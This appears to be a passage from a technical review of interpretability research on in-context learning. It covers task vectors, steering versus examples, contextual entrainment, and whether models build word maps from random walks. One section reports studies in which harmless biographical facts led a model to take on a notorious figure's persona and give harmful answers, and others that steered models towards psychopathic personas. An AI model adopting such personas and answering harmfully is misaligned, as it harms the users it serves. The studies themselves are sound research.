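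Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and taking those heads' average outputs from the other. Accuracy always fell, but usually by less when the heads were chosen with instructions and the outputs came from demonstrations than in the reverse case. The instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, but a larger one than the main demonstration heads play in following instructions.

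Adding both vectors at once beat adding either one alone in three of the four models in the table. The exception was the base Llama 3.1 8B, where the fixed layer was a poor choice. The two vectors may carry different information, but adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from making a larger edit.

Instruction tuning made instruction vectors more effective, but it did not increase the number of shared heads or make their outputs more similar across the two kinds of prompt. Davidson and colleagues conclude that tuning creates an alternative way of inferring the task instead of adapting the one used for demonstrations. Yet when they added instruction vectors from tuned models to the corresponding base models, accuracy rose substantially in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, though not in the Llama 3.2 models. So some base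 models can already use such a vector, even if they don't form an equally good one from an instruction.

Choosing heads differently gives a different result. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) passed each head's output through the final matrix to see which words scored highest. They kept heads whose top ten tokens included a description of the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms, in at least 10% of prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

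These heads also affect the model's output. Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts for capital cities, scaled up the averages, and patched them into prompts like "Japan:", which specify no task. Averages from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts, while averages from a related task, naming currencies, did not. Across 17 tasks, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance.

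The two studies are compatible. Heads whose output describes the task in words probably respond to the task however the prompt presents it, like the concept heads that Opiełka and colleagues selected. Demonstrations and instructions can therefore share some task information even though the heads with the largest effects on the answer mostly differ between the two.

### Examples as evidence, vectors as prior odds

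Prompts and vectors could also combine by a simple rule without using the same heads. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one based on Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence. In logarithms, the two add up. Here the hypothesis is that the model should answer in a certain way, for instance as a narcissist would. Each example in the prompt is evidence for it, and a steering vector changes the prior odds:

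$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $N$ is the number of examples, and $m$ is the strength of the vector. The constant $b$ is the log of the prior odds, and $\gamma$ and $a$ set how much the examples and the vector count. Earlier work found that each additional example adds less evidence, so the exponent $1-\alpha$ makes the evidence grow more slowly than $N$.

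The last term assumes that the belief depends on how far the hidden state lies along one direction. Adding a vector in that direction then changes the log-odds by the same amount in every prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified model. In that model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the steering strength, so the log-odds between two tokens change linearly with the strength.

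Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which $p$ reaches 50%:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{am + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $a = 1$. Without a vector, $N^* = (4/0.5)^2 = 64$. A vector of strength 2 halves the distance to zero, and $N^*$ falls to $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$. The vector always adds 2 to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the number of examples:

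| Examples | Probability without the vector | Probability with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A small change in either the prompt or the vector can therefore make a large difference near the crossing point and almost none far from it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. They used five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. The vector was the difference between the average states for answers that fit the persona and for answers that didn't. They fitted the constants on some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. The average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B. The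 correlation between predicted and actual crossing points was 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

These are good fits, but the held-out data came from the same personas and models as the training data, and the formula describes averages over many prompts. It fitted less well (0.87) for traits the model already favoured, such as an interest in science. The formula failed with very strong vectors, and answers drifted towards chance even after many examples. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. The main tests covered only choices between two answers, although the formula did well (0.96) on a three-label sentiment task with swapped labels.

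The fit does not show that examples and vectors change the same internal state, because two separate mechanisms would produce the same curve if each added to the score of the same answer. One of Bigelow and colleagues' checks suggests a difference inside the model. When they extracted vectors from prompts that already contained examples, the vectors' direction changed abruptly after the first example. These vectors steered less well than vectors from a single question when both were scaled to the same length.

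A more direct reason to doubt that a vector can stand in for evidence is that the same estimate can also rest on different amounts of evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 may both expect heads half the time. If they start with all rates equally likely, their estimate after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. One more head moves the first person's estimate to 0.60 but the second's only to 0.51. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current estimate a belief's content and define its weight as the number of new observations the belief is worth.

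They steered models towards the prediction that a record of coin tosses would have produced, and then added 16 new tosses. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the new tosses undid the vector's effect, while an unrelated passage of the same length did not. The vector had reproduced the record's prediction, but not the resistance to new evidence that the record would have given it. In Qwen3.8-27B, where most layers use a recurrent state instead of ordinary attention, the vector's effect persisted after the new tosses. The results for the first two models differ from Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which the vector's contribution $am$ stays the same however many examples follow. The formula may still hold for choosing between two personas, which is a different problem from estimating a rate.

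Even two prompts with the same evidence can differ in how much weight a model gives it. Across nine models, a full record of 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary of its counts as much as 9 to 151. When the models first wrote down the counts as part of their reasoning, both versions counted as much as 58 to 67 new tosses. Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that a model keeps the answer but not the evidence behind it, and recovers the weight by rereading the text, which a vector doesn't supply.

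*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies a related belief model to graphs that a model learns from its prompt.

### Facts that change unrelated answers

In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the examples directly demonstrate the behaviour being tested. Prompts can also change answers on topics they never mention. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about the life of a notorious historical figure without naming the person. Each fact, such as a birthplace or a taste in music, was harmless by itself. They then asked the model who it was and, separately, asked open questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

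With about six facts, the model identified itself as that person half the time, and by 15 facts it did so almost always. The curve had the S-shape that the belief model predicts. Over the same range, answers to the five open questions became much more harmful, and their average alignment score, assigned by another model, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from 91 to 74, partly because many of them have little to do with the persona.

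Berczi and colleagues found similar but weaker shifts in Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, and with some other personas. The effect depends on whether the facts point to a character the model already knows. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no shift, even with 90 facts, although fine-tuning on the same lists had changed models' behaviour in earlier work.

The model may just be playing a part. A reader who tried a similar prompt found that Llama 3.3 70B commented on the profile it seemed to be receiving, and Berczi and colleagues replied that persona shifts from prompts are largely role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested 15 historical personas on the same model and looked for internal changes using probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. A description of the persona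 or a list of biographical facts changed what the model said but barely changed which statements the probes classed as true.

False claims that the person would have believed kept slightly higher truth scores than false claims the person would have rejected. With 32 facts, this gap was about half as large as with a written description. Neutral facts and facts mixed from several personas did not reproduce the gap, so it depended on the facts forming a coherent character. Like any probe result, this shows only what can be decoded from the model's representations.

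A vector is often a poor substitute for this kind of prompt. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B to imitate public figures scored 51.4, while prompting it scored 89.1. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting, at 90.8 compared with 87.9. Expressing a general tendency may only require shifting the model's activations in one direction, whereas imitating a particular person also requires many specific facts.

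### Words that become likely because they appeared

A prompt can affect a model's output without specifying a task or a persona. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a token becomes more likely merely because it appeared earlier in the prompt, which they call contextual entrainment. After "Greece is located on the continent of", Llama 3.1 8B gives "Asia" a low probability. Putting "Japan is in Asia" or just the word "Asia" before that text raises the probability.

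They tested this with facts from many relations in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The added text was a fact of the same kind, a fact of another kind, or a single random word such as "Promotion". In every case, the word from the added text became more probable, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Ordinary induction can't explain the effect of the random words, because it requires the current token to have appeared earlier in the text.

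Meaning still affects the size of the increase. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. For example, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". Related facts could also help the model. After "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia shifted its prediction to "Spanish".

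To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads an on-off switch and trained the switches by gradient descent. The training rewarded a larger lead of the correct answer over the distracting word and penalised switching off many heads. For capital cities, it selected 36 heads. The table gives averages on held-out prompts:

| Prompt and model | Logit of correct answer | Logit of distracting word | Rank of distracting word |
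|---|---|---|---|
| No added text, all heads on | 19.51 | 8.75 | 1,757 |
| Added text, all heads on | 20.68 | 12.99 | 38 |
| Added text, 36 heads off | 21.21 | 8.01 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads removed most of the distraction and lowered accuracy on spelling correction and translation from demonstrations by at most about three percentage points, so these heads are not essential for in-context learning in general. But the edit does more than cancel entrainment. It raised the correct answer's lead to 13.20, compared with 10.76 without a distraction, because the training rewarded a larger lead rather than a return to the normal one.

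Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each of 15 relations and concluded that the heads are specific to each relation. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found more overlap in the same model. They searched for 80 heads at a time, using either one of 19 relations or a mixture of them. Of the 80 heads found with the mixture, 75 also appeared in at least one single-relation set. Switching off the mixed set worked about as well as switching off the set for the relation being tested, while switching off random heads had little effect or made the distraction worse.

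Whole sentences show the same effect. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured it in 26 models as the average gain in log-probability per token when the prompt contains the sentence $c$ before the question $q$:

$$E = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i=1}^{|c|} \left[\log p(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log p(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right]$$

Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $c_{<i}$ are the tokens before token $i$. Putting "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo made that sentence a more likely answer. The effect weakened as models grew larger.

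Because of entrainment, a comparison with an empty prompt can't show that the model learned a task from the examples. Suppose a model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.001 for a good film review with no examples, and 0.60 after six labelled reviews. If the same six reviews with shuffled labels give 0.45, the correct pairing accounts for only $\log(0.60/0.45) = 0.29$ of the total gain in log probability, $\log(0.60/0.001) = 6.40$. The rest could come from entrainment, or from learning which labels to choose between. Testing another prompt that mentions both labels in an unrelated sentence would help separate these two causes.

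The control matters most when the answer appears in the prompt, as labels usually do. In the running example, "chaud" does not appear, so entrainment on that word can't explain the translation. In Bigelow and colleagues' questions, "yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so making both words more likely would not, on average, favour the persona.

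## Word representations learned from a random walk

A prompt can also give familiar words new relations to each other. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words on a hidden map and gave a model only a long list of the words a walker on the map would pass. The model's states for the words gradually took on the shape of the map. Researchers disagree about whether the model uses this shape to predict the next word or the shape is a by-product of copying.

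### The graph-tracing task

The map is a graph, a set of words with links between neighbours. In the main version, 16 words sit in random places on a 4×4 grid, each linked to the words directly above, below, left and right of it. Suppose the top row is "apple, bird, car, egg" and the second row is "house, milk, plane, opera". A random walk moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour, so it could start "apple bird milk plane opera". After "bird", the valid next words are "apple", "car" and "milk".

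The prompt contains no instructions, and the ordinary meanings of the words don't help. Park and colleagues scored the model by the total probability it gave to all neighbours of the current word. A word on this grid has three neighbours on average, so guessing evenly among the 16 words scores about 0.19.

Other experiments used a ring of ten words and a hexagonal lattice of 30. The ring prompts were lists of randomly chosen neighbouring pairs instead of walks. Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 8B. Results were similar for its instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.2 1B, and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

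### Averaged states and Dirichlet energy

To see the shape, Park and colleagues averaged each word's residual-stream states at one layer over the last 50 tokens of the prompt. They ran one prompt for each possible starting word so that no word was missing. For the grid, this gives 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these vectors differ most, and the first two give each word a position on a two-dimensional plot.

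After a long prompt, the plot for layer 26 of 32 looks like the grid, although the outer words are squeezed together. The hidden map can also override ordinary meaning. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but nearly opposite each other at layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

A flat plot leaves out most of the 4,096 dimensions, so they also measured the structure with Dirichlet energy:

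$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar states. It would also be low if all the vectors shrank, so *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the same sum over all pairs of words.

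Take a line of four words, a–b–c–d, and give each a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere:

$$a = (1,0,0,0), \quad b = (0,1,0,0), \quad c = (0,0,1,0), \quad d = (0,0,0,1)$$

Every pair of vectors is at the same squared distance, 2, so the vectors contain no information about the line. The line has three links, and the sum counts each link in both directions, so the energy is 12. The sum over all pairs is 24, so the normalised energy is 12/24 = 0.50.

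Park and colleagues proved that if the vectors minimise the energy while still varying in several directions, their first principal components are the coordinates mathematicians commonly use to draw a graph. This is why low energy and a recognisable plot go together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the measured components had cosine similarities with these coordinates of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.93–0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

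### Geometry before accuracy

As the prompt grew longer, the energy fell and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and that this reorganisation then allows it to make valid predictions. They suggested that the model implicitly minimises this energy.

They also considered a simpler explanation, that the model looks up the current word earlier in the prompt and repeats what came next. For a graph of $n$ words and a prompt of $l$ tokens, they estimated the accuracy of such a lookup as the chance that the current word has already appeared:

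$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}$$

On a 25-word grid, a lookup that needs one earlier appearance of a word would be 98% accurate after 100 tokens. The model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then more steeply, which didn't fit this lookup or one that needs two earlier appearances. The steeper rise began later on larger grids, following a power law.

This comparison rules out a perfect lookup but not gradual copying. The model may need many earlier occurrences before its induction heads make the valid words outweigh the rest of its vocabulary. On the hexagonal lattice, accuracy was generally below the lookup curves, so copying could in principle explain all of the model's accuracy there.

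Park and colleagues also tested a structure that conflicted with the model's existing knowledge, by putting the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The first two principal components still showed the normal weekly cycle, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order. So the model can predict correctly even when the structure from the prompt isn't the largest one in its states.

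### Moving a word on the map

Timing can't show that the model uses the geometry, so Park and colleagues also ran a small causal test. They took the state at the last word of the prompt, changed its first two or three principal components to match those of another word, and left the rest unchanged. If the last word is "bird" and the edit moves its state to the position of "sand", the edit succeeds if the model predicts a neighbour of "sand". They tried every other word as the target in each of 1,000 prompts. The table shows how often the most likely next word was a neighbour of the target.

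| Edit to the last word's state | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Random vector | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| First two components | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| First three components | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The edit clearly changes the prediction, but Park and colleagues call the experiment rudimentary and claim only that the components have "some" causal role.

It also has two possible explanations. The later layers might use the position on the map to find nearby words. Or the components might help to identify the current word, since they are the directions in which the words' averages differ most. In that case, the edit causes the later layers to process "bird" as if it were "sand" and retrieve what followed "sand" earlier in the prompt. Both explanations predict the numbers in the table.

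### The case for induction

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that a model can do the task by recalling which words have followed the current one, without needing a map. This works because consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, "bird" is a valid prediction the next time "apple" appears. A model that has also seen "apple house" can divide its probability between "bird" and "house". The induction circuit does this recall, with previous-token heads passing information to induction heads.

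To test this, Arditi reproduced the grid experiment in Llama 3.1 8B with walks of 1,400 tokens, then zeroed the outputs of those of the model's 1,024 attention heads that scored highest for induction or for attention to the previous token.

| Heads set to zero | Approximate accuracy | Grid shape in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Present |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
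| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Present |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Lost |

Without the induction heads, accuracy was lower but still rose as the walk continued, whereas without the previous-token heads it levelled off.

The two rows with 32 specialised heads matter most to the dispute. Without the induction heads, the grid shape survived but accuracy fell by more than half, so the shape alone isn't enough for good predictions. Without the previous-token heads, both the shape and the accuracy were lost. A by-product account predicts this, because it holds that the previous-token heads both produce the shape and supply the induction heads.

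Someone who thinks the model builds a map could accept most of this. To build a map, a model must also learn which words occur next to each other, and previous-token heads are an obvious source of that information. Removing these heads would then destroy both the map and the predictions. The induction heads might read the map, in which case removing them would leave it intact but unused.

The conference abstract of Arditi's post states that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance, which is more than these ablations show. The heads are clearly necessary for high accuracy, but the ablations can't show that the model uses them only to copy word pairs. The experiment also covered only the grid. In the ring prompts, the second word of one pair and the first word of the next are usually not neighbours, so a circuit that recalled every word that had followed the current one would also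 recall some wrong words.

### How copying could produce the map

Arditi explains the grid shape by neighbour mixing. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current word's state. In a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour, and over many occurrences each neighbour takes its turn. A word's average state therefore contains the word itself plus an average of its neighbours:

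$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the original vector of word $i$, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. On the line a–b–c–d, the word a has one neighbour and b has two, so one mixing step gives

$$\tilde{a} = (1, 1, 0, 0), \quad \tilde{b} = (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), \quad \tilde{c} = (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5), \quad \tilde{d} = (0, 0, 1, 1)$$

The squared distances from a are now

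$$\|\tilde{a}-\tilde{b}\|^2 = 0.5, \qquad \|\tilde{a}-\tilde{c}\|^2 = 2.5, \qquad \|\tilde{a}-\tilde{d}\|^2 = 4$$

All three distances were 2 before the step. They now follow the order of the line, and the normalised energy has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18, although no part of the calculation was designed to find a structure or minimise the energy.

Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each word on the grid. The vectors' principal components showed no structure before mixing and a clear 4×4 grid after one mixing step.

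Individual states in the model show signs of the same process. In Arditi's arrangement, "plane" and "egg" were both neighbours of "math". When "math" followed "plane", its state tended to lie between the average states for "plane" and "math". When it followed "egg", its state tended to lie between the averages for "egg" and "math". The other word pairs behaved similarly. This dependence on the previous word would not be expected if each word simply moved to a fixed place on the map.

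The calculation simplifies attention heads by adding the previous state unchanged. A real head passes that state through learned matrices, which keep only part of it. Arditi raises a more serious problem: previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

Park and colleagues' averaging method makes this problem worse. Their window always covers the last 50 tokens, so a longer prompt doesn't give each word more occurrences to average over. If all the mixing came from the preceding word, a window near the start of the walk should show nearly the same grid as one near the end. It doesn't, so some of the structure must come from information that the model gathers over a longer stretch of the prompt.

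### Why the map takes time to form

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory of this slower process. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original study. The theory assumes four patterns of attention: to earlier occurrences of the same word, to occurrences of its neighbours, to all the words, and to the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B, these patterns accounted for more than 70% of attention connections.

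Under these assumptions, the states of one word become more alike as the prompt grows, because each averages over more of the walk. Attention to neighbours also repeats something like the mixing step from layer to layer, each time removing more of the differences between neighbouring words. Patterns that change gradually across the graph, which Yang, Tanaka and Hu call low-frequency, last longest. A word's ordinary meaning usually has nothing to do with its place on the graph, so much of that meaning is lost.

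On the line of four words, a second mixing step lowers the normalised energy from 0.18 to 0.15, close to the minimum of 0.146. The words reach that minimum when they lie along a single direction at positions proportional to 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92. The energy would be zero only if all four vectors were identical.

This agrees with the observation that the energy in real models falls but never reaches zero. Yang, Tanaka and Hu found that as the total energy fell across the layers, the energy in the most gradual patterns increased. They conclude that the energy falls because of how attention averages the states, not because the model is optimizing to lower it, as the original study proposed. The averaging also gives more weight to words that the walk visits often, which explains why the outer words in the plots are squeezed together.

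The theory takes the attention patterns as given and assumes the other parts of each layer are well behaved, and its main result is proven only in the limit of unlimited context and depth. It explains how the map could form, but not whether the model uses it. It also predicts that models should tolerate errors in the walk. When 1% of the steps jumped to a random word, Llama 3.1 8B eventually stopped predicting invalid steps. An induction circuit could do the same, because each wrong transition is much rarer than the correct ones.

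### Transitions that never appeared

A model that only copies word pairs can't predict a pair that never occurred, so withholding some pairs should separate the two accounts. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Gemma 2 27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. Each place on their 4×4 grid had four words instead of one, and whenever the walk reached a place, the prompt showed one of its words at random. They left certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the prompt.

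Suppose one place has the words "dog" and "cat" and a neighbouring place has "bread" and "cheese". The prompt might contain "dog bread", "cat bread" and "cat cheese" but never "dog cheese". After a long prompt, the model still gave words like "cheese" higher scores after "dog" than words from places that weren't neighbours. Between short and long prompts, this lead grew by 2.2 standard deviations for the withheld pairs, compared with 2.7 when no pairs were withheld.

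This is evidence against the strictest version of the copying account, in which a head recalls only what followed the exact same word. But the four words at each place had similar meanings, such as four animals or four foods. An induction head that matches similar words could match "dog" to an earlier "cat" and recall the word that followed it, "cheese". Some heads in Llama-2-7b, called concept induction heads, do copy by meaning. Hosseini and colleagues ran no causal interventions, so their results don't show which mechanism made the predictions. Repeating the experiment with unrelated words at each place would be more decisive.

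### Erasing the map

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether accuracy depends on the part of the state that contains the map. Ransome ran the grid task ten times in Llama 3.1 8B, with the same words in the same places, and pooled the first two principal components from each run. Three directions captured 93.3% of the variation among these components. Ransome then removed those three directions from the model's states while the model processed ten new walks of 1,500 tokens.

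| Edit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Random three-dimensional subspace removed | 89.7% |
| Map subspace removed | 69.5% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads removed | 28% |
| Same heads and map subspace removed | 20% |

Removing three of the 4,096 dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the information in them affects the model's predictions. The model still did far better than chance without them, so it doesn't depend on them entirely.

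The random subspace is a weak control. Three random directions contain on average less than 0.1% of a state's squared length, so removing them hardly changes anything. The map subspace consists of directions in which the words differ strongly. A fairer control would remove an equally large difference between the words that is unrelated to their places on the grid.

Ransome also removed the subspace and the previous-token heads together to see whether the two edits removed the same thing. Removing the top two heads and the subspace did more damage than either edit alone. Removing 32 heads lowered the model's score to 28%, and erasing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, essentially no better than chance. Ransome puts chance at 18.8%, but random guessing scores 19.8% because a walk visits the well-connected inner words more often.

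Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the previous-token heads help, though not all of it. (Ransome's summary of the earlier result attributes the loss of the grid shape to ablating induction heads, but in Arditi's experiment only the previous-token heads had that effect.)

The subspace result is weaker evidence against the copying account than it seems. Induction heads rely on information about the preceding word, and in a random walk, averaging states that contain this information produces the grid shape. Erasing the subspace may therefore remove some of what induction heads need for their lookup, as well as some of the current word's identity. That would lower accuracy even if no component used the distances between words. So the experiment shows that the model uses information in the subspace, but it doesn't show that the model uses the arrangement of words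 there as a map.

Another of Ransome's results supports neighbour mixing. The map appeared in nearly the same plane of the residual stream on every run when the words kept their places, but the planes barely overlapped when the same words were rearranged. Mixing predicts this because each word's state contains the vectors of its neighbours in that arrangement.

How much the subspace matters may also depend on the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found that erasing a similar subspace did more harm once the prompt demonstrated a task that requires the map.

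### Two maps in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sequences that alternated 100-token stretches of a walk on a 4×4 grid with stretches of a walk on a 16-word ring, and varied the share of each. They conclude that the model both copies transitions and infers the overall structure.

Part of their evidence is a belief model fitted to the accuracy curves. The fit suggested that the language model needs more evidence to accept the grid, which has 24 links, than the ring, which has 16. They argue that induction heads would treat both graphs alike. But in walks of equal length, each transition appears about one and a half times as often on the ring as on the grid, so copying could also favour the ring.

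They also examined prompts that drew equally on the grid and the ring, with both using the same 16 words. Both shapes were visible in the principal components, in subspaces at right angles to each other. They expected copying to produce a single blend instead. Principal components are always at right angles, so that part of the result is automatic. Running the neighbour-mixing calculation on the same mixed walks would show whether a blend can produce both shapes.

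Kowalyshyn and colleagues' energy figures don't support their claim that the geometry improves with context, along with accuracy. They adjusted the energy for how many neighbours each word has, and lower values still mean that neighbours are more alike. For the ring, the value rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076. This change is in the wrong direction and smaller than the uncertainty. Unrelated vectors would score about 1.07, so the states had some ring structure at both lengths, with no sign that it increased.

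The causal experiments are more substantial. For steering, Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the last word's state over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts and took the difference. They added this vector to the last word's state in new ring prompts, and measured how far the model's preference moved from the ring neighbours of that word towards its grid neighbours. As a share of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, the averages over layers 20–28 were:

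| Strength | Grid-minus-ring vector | Random vector of the same length | Vector from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The controls show that the vector's direction matters, but at its natural size the vector closed only 9% of the gap, and closing 45% took an edit five times as large. The vector may also do something simpler than select a graph. A grid walk visits the inner words more often than the corners, while a ring walk visits every word equally often. If the words kept their places across prompts, the vector could work partly by making the inner words more likely, since they are also the most common grid neighbours.

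Activation patching had a much larger effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt from each graph and both ending in the same word. In each pair, they copied the last word's state from the clean prompt into the corrupted one. The patch closed 60% of the gap at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30.

Results this late in a 32-layer model give little evidence about whether the model uses a map. By layer 30, the copied state probably contains a nearly finished answer, whether the model found it by using a map or by recalling earlier transitions. The effect at layer 16 is more informative, but induction heads may already have moved some of the recalled words to the last position.

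Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out recall by separately measuring the preference for neighbours whose link to the last word never appeared in the corrupted prompt. This preference was negative after patching at layer 16 (−2.8) but positive at layer 26 (0.5) and layer 30 (2.0). They take this as evidence that the patch carries more than the transitions the model has seen.

The clean prompt, however, could contain those links. A 1,400-token walk on the grid crosses each of the 24 links about 58 times on average. The copied state could therefore include words that the model had recalled from the clean prompt, even though the corrupted prompt lacked them. A patch would be evidence of a map if it made the model predict a neighbouring word whose link was missing from both prompts and whose meaning gave no clue to its place.

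## Whether a model can use what it has represented

The random-walk experiments mostly tested the model on predicting the next word of the walk, which it had been doing throughout the prompt. A model that has learned a map of the words should also be able to use it later, or to answer a different kind of question. Lepori and colleagues tested both. They call a representation deployable for tasks where it causally affects the model's response, and inert for other tasks.

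The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 13B. The hidden maps were grids or lines of 16 or 25 words. For lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

### Answering after a delay

The first experiment presented the walk in two ways. In one, the model's reply began with the walk, and the model continued it. In the other, the user's message contained the walk and a request for the next word, so a few formatting tokens separated the last word of the walk from the answer. Any neighbour of the last word counted as correct.

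Across 1,000 random placements of the words, the models reliably gave a valid word when they continued the walk but often failed to after the delay. Longer prompts did not help. Yet the map was equally good in both cases, as measured by the normalised Dirichlet energy and by how well distances between the words' states matched distances on the map. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models had the map but could not use it a few tokens later.

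The equal geometry is less surprising than it sounds, because these models process text from left to right. Text after the walk cannot change the model's states during the walk, so the two prompts could produce different maps only through the text before it.

The delay also adds a step for a model that only copies. When the model continues a walk, the last token is the current word, so induction heads can use it directly. After the delay, the last token is a formatting marker, so the model must first find the last word of the walk and then recall its neighbours. A model with induction heads but no map could therefore show the same drop in accuracy.

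### A new rule over the map

In the second task, adaptive world modelling, the prompt follows the walk with examples of a rule that links positions on the map, such as "two steps down". If "wing" is two rows below "city", the rule turns "city" into "wing". The model sees several such pairs and must apply the rule to a new word. The walk never demonstrates the rule directly, but the model has to work out the words' positions from it.

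The open models did poorly on nearly every map and rule. Their best grid results were about 40%, on the 4×4 grid, for both one step and two steps down. The answer to a one-step rule is always a neighbour of the query, so picking a random neighbour is right 53.3% of the time on the 16-word line, 52.1% on the 25-word line, 33.3% on the 4×4 grid and 31.2% on the 5×5 grid.

The two-step rule on the 4×4 grid also has a shortcut. Only eight of the 16 words have another word two rows below them. The prompt gave six of these pairs as examples, which used 12 words, and the query was a thirteenth. A model that guesses among the three words that aren't in the examples or the query will be right a third of the time. An accuracy of 40% is therefore weak evidence that the models used the map at all.

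To check whether the rule itself was too hard, Lepori and colleagues wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4×4 grid. So the models could often infer the rule when the prompt stated the positions.

They also measured the map in the states of the words in the rule examples, where it was less accurate than in the walk. They take this as further evidence that the models were not using the map, but neighbour mixing would produce the same result. In the walk, each word follows a neighbour, whereas in the examples it follows formatting or a word two steps away. The states of the words in the examples could therefore lose the map's shape even if the model was using the walk through attention.

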